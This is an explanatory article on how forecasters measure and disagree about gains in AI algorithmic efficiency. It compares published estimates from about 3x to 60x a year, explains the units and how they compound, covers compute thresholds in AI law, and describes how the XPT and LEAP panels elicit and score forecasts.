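# How forecasters disagree about near-term gains in AI algorithmic efficiency

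## What algorithmic efficiency is and how its growth is expressed

In AI, algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It rises when researchers find better network designs, training procedures or ways of choosing training data. Forecasters disagree widely about how fast it will rise between now and 2030. Some of the disagreement is about the future, but some arises because they use the same words for different quantities or state the same quantity in different units.

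### Same score, less compute

Suppose a laboratory trains a language model that answers 70% of the questions on a test correctly. The training run takes 3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications used to measure training compute. A year later, another team reaches 70% on the same test with 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The later run needed a third of the compute, so algorithmic efficiency rose by a factor of three, or 3x, in that year.

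Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early measurement of this kind at OpenAI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They counted the FLOP needed to train later designs to the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 that number had fallen 44-fold. Training compute is the number of passes through the training images multiplied by the operations per pass, so reducing either one can save compute. EfficientNet, the most efficient design they measured, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the operations per pass. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, used more than twice as many operations per pass as AlexNet but needed 11 times fewer passes, so its training took 4.3 times less compute overall.

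*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same rule to language models, counting an algorithm as two times better if it achieves the same result with half the compute. The paper applies this rule only to pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It excludes later improvements, such as prompting a model to write out intermediate steps, even though a user would notice them. Forecasters of "algorithmic progress" have to decide whether to count such gains.

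Estimating a yearly rate of efficiency gains also requires data on many models over an extended period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around 5x less training compute. This difference shows that two companies were at different levels of efficiency at the same time. Treating it as one month of progress would imply a gain of 5x a month, or 5¹² (about 244 million) times a year.

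The factor can also depend on the size of the run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture of experts, which activates only part of the network for each piece of text, might save 1.1x in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4x in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A figure such as "3x more efficient" is therefore incomplete without a performance level and a scale.

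### What it leaves out: chips, budgets and prices

A cheaper chip lowers the price of each operation but doesn't change the number of operations a run needs. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that, since 2023, AI chips have delivered roughly 49% more computation per dollar each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about a third less after a year if chips were its only cost, but it would still require 10²⁵ FLOP.

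A larger budget buys more operations. If the laboratory in the example above had tripled its spending without changing its methods, its score would probably have risen, but its algorithmic efficiency would have stayed the same.

The dollar cost of training depends on more than algorithms, so it can fall much faster than algorithmic efficiency improves. Hernandez and Brown compare the two for training a model to the image-recognition accuracy of a network called ResNet-50. The FLOP needed to reach that accuracy fell 10x in four years. In a public competition with the same target, entrants cut the dollar cost 184x, from $2,323 to $12.60, in less than a year. They benefited from cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip's capacity, as well as better chips and better algorithms.

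The price per token is an even less direct measure of algorithmic efficiency. Developers charge for the use of their models by the token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The price reflects the cost of running a finished model, as well as competition and the seller's margin. A developer can train a small model for longer than its size would normally justify, which makes it more expensive to train but cheaper to run. The price per token then falls while training efficiency, strictly measured, gets worse. Definitions of efficiency vary, however. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls one model more efficient than another if it uses less compute in training or in operation. The figures below refer to training.

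### Effective compute

Developers improve their algorithms and enlarge their training runs at the same time. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. It is the amount of compute that methods from the reference date would have needed to get the same score. If the reference date is that of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP run, the second team's 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP is multiplied by 3, which gives 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute. This equals the first run's compute because the two runs had the same score.

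Hernandez and Brown estimated the growth in effective compute for the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018. Physical compute grew 300,000-fold and efficiency grew 25-fold on their image-classification measure, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew 7.5 million-fold. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper. Their caution is justified because the 25-fold figure came from one image task, while the largest experiments of 2018 included systems that played games or processed language.

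Yearly growth rates multiply in the same way. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest models has recently grown about 5x a year. If efficiency also rose 3x a year, effective compute would grow about 15x a year.

### The units, and what they become after four years

Forecasters state the rate as a yearly factor (g), as orders of magnitude per year (OOM/year), or as a halving time. OOM/year is log₁₀(g), the number of powers of ten gained in a year. The halving time is the time it takes for the compute needed for a fixed performance to fall by half. In years, it equals log(2)/log(g), so a halving time of m months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/m). The halving time is also the doubling time of effective compute when physical compute stays constant, and *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) presents it this way.

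The table assumes a constant rate. Its last column is for a capability that initially takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

| Yearly factor | OOM/year | Halving time | Factor after four years | Compute then needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.18 | 20.5 months | about 5x | 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2x | 0.30 | 12 months | 16x | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3x | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 81x | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6x | 0.78 | 4.6 months | 1,296x | 7.7 × 10²² FLOP |
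| 16x | 1.20 | 3 months | 65,536x | 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP |

Small differences in annual growth rates compound into large ones. If one person expects 2x a year and another expects 3x, their forecasts will differ by a factor of about five by late 2030, four years on, because the ratio between their rates, 1.5, compounds each year. If the rate changes from year to year, the total gain is the product of the yearly factors, so 2x, 3x, 3x and then 6x make 108x.

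Rounding a growth rate can noticeably change a forecast over several years. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models, which converts to 0.45 OOM/year. Pueyo's newsletter article *The $100M Worker* (2026) rounds this to roughly 0.5 OOM/year. Over four years, halving every eight months gives a gain of 2⁶, or 64x, while 0.5 OOM/year gives 100x.

Specialists misjudge compounding too. Bengio and colleagues write that if efficiency improves by 6x a year, their upper bound for current estimates, developers could reach equivalent capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But at 6x a year, the saving passes 100x in about two years and seven months. A saving of 10 to 100 times over four years corresponds to about 1.8x to 3.2x a year, which is the lower half of their range.

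Forecasters therefore compare such answers on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. Suppose one person expects growth of 1.5x a year and another expects 6x, which compound to about 5x and 1,296x after four years. The ordinary average of the four-year figures is about 650x, or 5x a year, so the slower forecast barely affects the result. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 81x, or 3x a year. Orders of magnitude (OOM) can also be added where growth factors have to be multiplied. Annual growth of 5x in physical compute (0.70 OOM) and 3x in efficiency (0.48 OOM) gives 1.18 OOM/year of effective compute. Halving times can't be added this way. If better use of a model's parameters alone would halve the compute needed in 24 months, and better use of data alone would halve it in 12, the two together would halve it in 8.

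### Who needs the rate

Algorithmic efficiency is a large part of capability forecasts. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025 from 38 benchmarks, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. With training compute held fixed, better algorithms would have added around 0.3 units a year (plausible range 0.1 to 0.5). Algorithms would account for a larger share of the gains if spending on chips slowed.

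Legislators need to know the rate of efficiency growth because several laws set thresholds in training compute. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* says that under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will fall below the EU threshold in 3.3 years if efficiency doubles every year, in 2.1 years if it grows 3x a year, in 15 months at 6x and in 10 months at 16x. The Act requires the European Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary and lists "algorithmic improvements" among the possible grounds, so how often it will need to amend them depends on the rate.

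Growth in physical compute has the opposite effect. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A fixed compute threshold can therefore cover more and more models while missing capable ones that needed less compute.

*The Closing Window* (2026) considers a worse case, in which dangerous models become trainable on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. It cites estimates of past progress from 3x to 60x a year, which compound over four years to gains of 81-fold and about 13-million-fold. Even a correct forecast of the rate would not determine how long a threshold stays useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers can also stay below a threshold by training a model on another model's outputs, or gain capability by using more compute when the model answers.

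### Panels and quantile forecasts

Past measurements are not enough to determine how fast algorithmic efficiency will grow in the years ahead, so researchers also ask people for forecasts. Members of a forecasting panel give numerical answers to the same questions, often with written reasons, so that the organisers can compare the answers and later score them. Some members are domain experts, such as machine-learning researchers. Others are superforecasters, who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The two groups can differ a good deal. Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% to a sharp acceleration of AI progress, while superforecasters gave 8%.

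A quantile forecast gives several values, each with the chance that the outcome will fall below it, so it shows how sure the forecaster is in a way that a single number can't. For the efficiency gain over four years, a forecaster might give 5x at 5%, 81x at 50% and 1,300x at 95%. She then sees a 5% chance of a gain smaller than 5x, a 5% chance of one larger than 1,300x, and equal chances of one above or below 81x. Her forecast is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, because each value is about 16 times the one before it, but lopsided on an ordinary scale, where the lowest value is 76 below the middle one and the highest is more than 1,200 above it.

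The formulas above convert each of her values into the other units. Converting to halving times reverses the order of her percentiles, because a faster rate means a shorter halving time. Her 5% value for the gain, equivalent to 1.5x a year, therefore becomes her 95% value for the halving time, 20.5 months.

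## Why estimates of the past rate differ

Forecasters usually start from the past rate of improvement and adjust it. For language models, published estimates of that rate run from about 2x to about 60x a year, so two forecasters who both expect past progress to continue can still disagree widely. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, built a model of automated AI research and found that existing estimates disagreed more about the rate of efficiency progress than about any other input, by an order of magnitude.

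### Pre-training from 2012 to 2023: about 3x a year

The best-known estimate is the halving time of eight months that Ho and colleagues published in 2024. They gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Each evaluation measured a model's loss on WikiText or the Penn Treebank, two standard collections of English text. The loss falls as the model predicts the text better.

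Their method starts from a scaling law, a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D tokens of training text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues modeled algorithmic progress by letting the effective values of N and D grow exponentially with the year. If better algorithms make each parameter e^a times as effective every year, and each token e^b times as effective, a developer can shrink the model and dataset by those factors and still reach the same loss. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(a+b) a year. They estimated that factor at about 2.8x, which most people round to 3x. The 95% interval for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to rates between 5.3x and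 1.8x a year.

The formula treats all laboratories in a given year as having equally good algorithms and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review whose author worked on the 2024 paper, calls this "clearly false". If the laboratories with the best methods also have the largest budgets, the effects of methods and budgets are hard to separate in the fit. The review cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the error could make the estimate too high or too low. He argues that true growth might be as much as nine times slower on a logarithmic scale, which would turn 2.8x a year into about 1.1x. The review also recalculates the interval for the 2024 estimate, which people quote as "3x", from updated data and gets a wider range of 1.5x to 64x.

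### Benchmark scores since 2023: about 6x

In December 2025 Ho and colleagues turned from text prediction to benchmarks. They used 1,324 scores to place 179 models on one capability scale, then related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within three Meta families (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1). Models in a family share a training recipe, so differences between them should come from compute alone. The estimate of k was then used to calculate b for the other models. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since k averaged 0.168, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

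The result depends heavily on k, which enters the calculation twice. When k is low, the calculation attributes less of the observed improvement to compute and more to algorithms, and matching a given improvement by compute alone would take a larger increase in compute. LLaMA 2's k of 0.20 gives an estimate of 4x a year, while LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 20x. The researchers distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no good reason to drop it. The headline number comes from only twelve models, four in each family.

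They also tried other methods on much the same data.

| Method | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the three LLaMA families | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| The same k, following the models with the highest b | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| Distilled models included, with Qwen 2.5 as a fourth family | 5x | 2x to 40x |
| k from all models with compute estimates | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20x | 7x to 40x |
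| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10x | 2x to 400x |

Some of the ranges are 95% intervals, while the last is the spread between capability levels. The low figure of 2.7x is known to be biased downward. Later models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a regression across all of them attributes some of the algorithmic gains to compute. None of these methods is clearly right, and the estimate varies from roughly 3x to 20x depending on which one a forecaster picks.

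### Catching up: 16x or 60x

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. For example, if the first model to reach a score used 10²⁵ FLOP, later developers may reach the same score with less. Frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the best models. Measuring it directly would require training an old design with far more compute than anyone gave it at the time. Nobody has run those experiments, so researchers extrapolate from smaller ones.

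Catching up can be easier than leading. A developer can use distillation, training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation requires a stronger model to exist already, so it spreads capabilities without directly advancing the best of them. Developers also learn from a rival's success that a goal is attainable, and sometimes how to attain it. But catch-up figures can miss large gains too, because they measure progress only after a capability first appears. Hernandez and Brown argued that efficiency might often improve faster before then, because old methods might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to reach the capability at all.

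The highest recent estimate is for catch-up progress and comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The main analysis combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for 80 models from 2023 to 2025 with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), the author picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and drew a line through them. The slope of that line gives the yearly saving in compute at that threshold.

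The slopes range from 2.1x a year at the 50-point threshold to about 30,000x at 45. Their median is 16x, but the ordinary average of the yearly factors is about 2,500x, nearly all of it due to the 45-point threshold. MIRI's author instead averaged the slopes on a logarithmic scale, choosing the weights by judgement and giving none to thresholds of 50 points or more. The result was 57x, which the author rounded to 60x. After considering other evidence, the author expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

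The 45-point threshold shows how the method can go wrong. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to pass it, in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. The author acknowledges that nobody made a tenfold algorithmic advance in that week. Errors in the compute estimates also matter, because the method looks for the model that used the least compute at each level and so tends to select models whose estimates are too low. Early versions of the analysis gave around 200x because of a few such errors.

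A comparison within one company avoids some of these problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10²³ and scored higher. That is an 11-fold saving, or about 47x a year. However, the later model writes out long chains of reasoning, and it produced some 60 million tokens in answering the index's questions, against 8.5 million for the earlier one. Generating those extra tokens each time someone uses the model offsets some of the compute saved in training.

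In the comments on the post, a critic argued that the 60x figure was largely due to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. The critic wanted separate figures for catching up with those models and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

When MIRI's author reran the analysis without Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. Llama 3.1-405B affected only the 25-point threshold, and other models had more influence even there. The thresholds at 30, 35 and 40 points, which involve neither model, gave 16x to 26x. The critic then withdrew the claim, but noted that dropping two data points had still moved the average noticeably. Even without Grok 3, the slope at 45 points was 3.5 orders of magnitude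 per year, or about 3,000x, which is hard to believe as a rate of algorithmic progress, so the median is the safer estimate.

The critic still thought that the method overstated catch-up progress, because developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them for the benchmarks or trained them on text that contains the questions. But the critic accepted that 3x was too low an estimate of catch-up progress, and the critic and the author ended with similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025. The author predicted that by September 29, 2026, a model would reach 65 with as little as 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP of training, 20x less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The critic predicted about 3 × 10²³, or 13x less.

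### Gains that grow with the size of the run

A single yearly factor implies that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by looking for the innovations behind the trend. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements were worth less than 2x. Together they made the model 7.9x more efficient than an LSTM, the leading language design before the transformer arrived in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlap.

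Changes they didn't test, such as mixture of experts and better training data, add less than another 10x according to published estimates. The total at small scale is therefore under 100x, whereas the trend that Ho and colleagues reported in 2024 implies about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023.

Much of the missing gain appeared when the researchers varied the size of the run. The LSTM needed 7.9x as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29x as much to reach a harder one. This happens when one design's loss falls faster with compute than the other's, so the saving from switching depends on the size of the run. If the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks with compute C as C^(−p) for the LSTM and as C^(−q) for the transformer, with q larger than p, the saving grows in proportion to C^(1−p/q), where C is the LSTM's compute.

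Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute budgets. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to early transformers improves efficiency by a factor of 352. The change from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which better balances model size and training data, contributes a further factor of 3.7. Other innovations contribute a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year since 2012. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period could be as little as 20x, or 1.3x a year.

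The gap between the estimate of 2.1x a year and the 2024 paper's 2.8x is smaller than it looks, because the 2024 paper's total gain of 22,000x is about 2.5x a year when spread over the same eleven years. The totals still differ by a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data, many small innovations, or errors in the extrapolation.

The larger disagreement is over what the rate means. By one calculation, the efficiency advantage of mixture-of-experts transformers over LSTMs grows about 63% a year as training budgets increase, even if nobody changes the algorithm. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2x. A forecaster could therefore predict rapid progress or none from the same series of models, depending on which design they compare those models with.

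An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple formula to show how growth in compute can be mistaken for better algorithms. Researchers usually write capability as C = A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of algorithms, and calculate A as C/T. Suppose the true relationship is instead C = min(A, T) × T, so that better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. While T is smaller than A, capability equals T². Doubling compute then quadruples capability, so C/T doubles and algorithms appear to be twice as good, although A hasn't changed.

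If this were the only explanation, efficiency gains would slow when compute stopped growing. But the same appendix suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large runs because they expected large runs. With flat compute budgets, they might have looked for other kinds of improvements, and past data can't show how many they would have found.

The experiments were small. The largest transformer had about 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale to which the results apply. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the exponents by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. They also concede that more careful tuning might improve how LSTMs scale. The evidence that some gains grow with compute is good, but the evidence for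 a multiplier such as 352x is much weaker. Scale also can't explain all of the gains, since Epoch AI observes that recent models improved during a year in which training compute grew little.

### Post-training and data

The 3x figure covers pre-training only. Since 2023, developers have also gained a good deal from post-training, the later phase in which they teach a model to follow instructions and to reason at length before answering. Ho and Berg, whose estimate Epoch AI includes in its review, estimate the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10x on science and mathematics benchmarks. If a single 10x gain falls within the two and a half years of MIRI's data, it adds 0.4 OOM/year to the average, raising it from 3x a year to about 7.5x. The gain would not recur unless developers found another advance of similar size.

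Including post-training makes the accounting harder. Developers publish little about the compute they use for it, and MIRI's totals generally leave it out. The author believes post-training compute was under 10% of pre-training compute for the great majority of the models, with Grok 4 an exception. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which a count of training FLOP doesn't include.

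Better data may explain more of the rise in efficiency than better algorithms do. Epoch AI's review estimates that efficiency has recently risen about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, but describes this rate as hard to reconcile with the history of model design. DeepSeek-V3 appeared nearly six years after GPT-2, so at 10x a year it would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two models' algorithms have much in common. The review suggests that carefully filtered text and synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, account for much of the difference in efficiency.

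Distillation shows how large such gains can be. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. But that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT was distilled from. If that is included, the first distilled model saves no compute, and savings appear only as BERT's training compute is spread across more distilled models.

Distillation alone probably doesn't account for the high estimates, though. When Ho and colleagues added distilled models to their 2025 analysis, the central estimate fell from 6x to 5x. The test is imperfect, because companies often don't disclose which models they have distilled. Epoch AI also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a recent model that used the same amount of training compute and does much better on a broad knowledge test. Using the scores of other GPT models, Epoch AI estimates a gain of 2x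 to 5x a year, near the lower estimates.

### The range in the International AI Safety Report

Readers outside the field are more likely to see these estimates in a summary than in the original papers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2x to 6x a year and attributes it to a 2024 study. The range is close to the interval that Ho and colleagues published that year, so it describes pre-training up to 2023, but the report defines efficiency more broadly. The chapter summary also presents the past rate as a projection, although the main text notes that experts disagree about whether the gains can continue.

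A range of 2x to 6x a year leaves out MIRI's median of 16x and three of the six central estimates that Ho and colleagues obtained in 2025. Even this range compounds to very different savings after four years, 16x at the low end and about 1,300x at the high end.

Other papers take different figures from the same literature. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about 6x a year for modern models but adopts 10x a year as a conservative figure for the growth of effective compute. Physical compute grows about 4x a year, so the 10x figure leaves only 2.5x for algorithms. *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3x to 60x. The low end is for pre-training in 2012–2023 and the high end is for catch-up progress in 2023–2025, so the range shouldn't be read as an interval around one unknown rate.

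### Differences of definition and of fact

By rough arithmetic, choices about what to measure could explain most of the gap between 3x and 60x. The unrounded figures, 2.8x and 57x, are 0.45 and 1.76 OOM/year, a difference of 1.31. Using MIRI's median instead of its weighted average, which changes only how the slopes are summarised, removes 0.55 of that. A 10x gain from reasoning models would account for another 0.4. The advantages of catching up, the change of benchmarks and any real acceleration would then have to explain the remaining 0.36 OOM/year, or about 2.3x a year.

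Several disagreements are about definitions, so more data would not resolve them. Forecasters have to decide whether to measure catch-up or frontier progress, whether to include post-training, and whether to count the compute used by a teacher model or to answer questions. They also have to choose a reference algorithm, a scale and a performance level. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that, for image classifiers, algorithms look less important when the performance level is easy to reach, because early models can reach it with a little more compute.

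Similar estimates can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first concerns pre-training compute, the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third comes from the prices companies charge to use their models. Similar rates for different quantities only weakly confirm one another, so all three estimates could be right, or only one.

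Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers don't know how much capability improves when compute increases and the recipe stays fixed. Changing this value, k, moves the 2025 estimate from 4x to 20x. They also lack reliable compute figures for many leading models from closed laboratories. They haven't tested whether the advantage of transformers over LSTMs keeps growing at the scale of modern training runs, and they don't yet know how much of the gain comes from data.

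It is also unclear whether the rate rose after 2023. Ho and colleagues found that the capabilities of the best models grew 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, but that growth reflects larger training runs as well as better algorithms. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of trials on artificial data that contained none.

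## How panels turn the subject into questions

Anyone who asks a panel to forecast algorithmic efficiency has to choose one of the quantities researchers have measured and define it exactly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get accurate forecasts from groups, has asked panels about AI in two ways. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), teams argued over their forecasts. Members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, answer a new survey about once a month.

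### From a topic to a number

Organisers start by finding something they can measure, because "How fast will algorithms improve?" is too vague to have a correct answer. A better question would be, "What is the least training compute that anyone will have used, by the end of 2030, to train a model that scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index?" This question has a date and a unit, and it resembles the predictions that MIRI's author exchanged with the critic.

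The organisers then write resolution criteria, the rules for determining the correct answer. In this example they would have to decide whether distilled models count, whose estimate of training compute to use when a developer publishes none, and what to do if Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index. Otherwise two forecasters could read the question differently and both claim afterwards to have been right. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the white paper on LEAP, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe such ambiguity as a weakness of earlier surveys. They also dropped one of their own questions, about AI in school lessons, because respondents had misinterpreted it.

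Precise criteria can exclude events that seem to qualify. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

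Organisers usually also supply background data to give everyone the same starting point, but those data may later be revised. LEAP panelists who forecast the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI saw a past value of 2%, which a later version of the same study put at about 4.1%. The median expert forecast for 2030 was 18%, nine times the value panelists saw but only about four times the revised one. Nobody knows what they would have forecast if they had seen 4.1%. The choice of background data would matter even more for algorithmic efficiency, because organisers could defend showing a past rate of either 3x or 16x a year.

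Panelists forecast an uncertain quantity by giving quantiles. Organisers can score these with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects the best score if she reports what she believes. A standard rule for the 25% quantile deducts 0.75 points for each unit by which the outcome falls below her value and 0.25 for each unit by which it exceeds her value. If she raises her value by one unit, she loses 0.75 points when the outcome is lower and gains 0.25 when it is higher. The expected loss and gain are equal when the chance of a lower outcome is 25%, so she has no reason to report a value she doesn't believe.

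Panelists also write rationales, and in some designs they read one another's rationales and revise their forecasts. Discussion can spread information that only one person had, but it makes the answers less independent. The organisers then summarise the forecasts, usually by taking the median, which a few extreme answers hardly affect.

### XPT: teams and persuasion

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the tournament (XPT) between June and October 2022. They considered long-term dangers to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and answered nearer-term questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

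The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Each team wrote a rationale that collected its members' arguments for higher and lower numbers. In the last stage, participants read another team's rationale and could revise their forecasts again.

Everyone forecast alone first, so researchers can compare people's initial views with their views after months of argument. The shared rationales are harder to use because a team may have included an argument that only one member believed, and readers can't match arguments to individual forecasts. Rewards for persuasion encourage people to spell out their reasons, but may also encourage them to argue for a view more firmly than they hold it. XPT included a question about the training efficiency of image classifiers, so it produced direct forecasts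 of algorithmic efficiency on one narrow task.

### LEAP: the same people, many surveys

For LEAP, the Institute looked for experts whom policymakers might consult, and recruited computer scientists who study AI, economists, employees of AI companies and staff of policy organisations. For instance, it found computer scientists through citation counts and top-rated conference papers, and company employees through their contributions to leading models. It also let invitees recommend others. The superforecasters came through Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of accurate forecasters. Most of the members of the public had taken part in the Institute's earlier studies.

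Murphy and colleagues give these figures for the first three waves, as the Institute calls its surveys:

| Group | People | Median time per survey | Basic pay per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | 44 minutes | $166.67 |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 90 minutes | $83.33 |
| Public | about 1,400 | 29 minutes | $8 |

The recorded response times are probably too low, because the timer stopped whenever a respondent left the survey page, even to look something up. Not everyone answers every survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

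Only about 7% of the experts on the Institute's lists completed a survey, so those who did may not be typical. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on the dangers of AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of invitees. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups, their main results barely changed. But weighting can correct only for characteristics that the organisers recorded. If people who expect rapid progress were keener to reply than others of the same age and profession, the bias would remain.

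The Institute also gives the four professional groups equal weight, so economists and policy staff would account for half the weight in the "median expert" on a technical subject such as training efficiency. Some of the policy staff, however, work at Epoch AI and know the subject well.

Each wave has five or six questions. For uncertain quantities, panelists typically give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Half of the probability lies outside that range, so readers have to assume a shape for the rest of a panelist's distribution to estimate the chance she gives to an extreme outcome. Panelists can compare their forecasts with other people's when the Institute publishes the results, but they don't debate in teams as the XPT participants did.

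The Forecasting Research Institute repeats some questions to see who has changed their mind. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a question about AI's importance in 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7 and the rise of humans scores 10. Nine months after the first survey, the average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. These averages include only the 264 people who answered both times. This restriction is important because 23% fewer experts completed the second wave than the first.

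Panelists explain their forecasts in plain text. Experts' rationales averaged 92 words in the first three waves, and superforecasters tended to write more. Human and AI judges score the rationales, and the Institute awards prizes for the best. It keeps the criteria secret so that participants can't write to fit them. The Institute's researchers also use the rationales to identify the arguments behind fast and slow forecasts. In Wave 4, for example, some forecasters attributed high company valuations and data center construction to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without more staff.

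The Institute's summary of that wave doesn't give the number of people who made each argument, so a rare view can look as important as a common one. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the Institute's blog post on the following wave left out nuance from the full report. Good Judgment had a stake in the question, which was when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting.

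### What LEAP panelists have forecast about AI research

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of Wave 4 (November and December 2025), includes no forecast of algorithmic efficiency. A question about it would have fit well, because the Institute designed the wave around the idea that AI systems might speed up their own development. The results cover five subjects: programming ability, the hiring of junior staff, the value of AI companies per employee, the arrival of very small companies worth $10 billion, and data-center capacity. A wave has five or six questions, so the summary can't have left out much.

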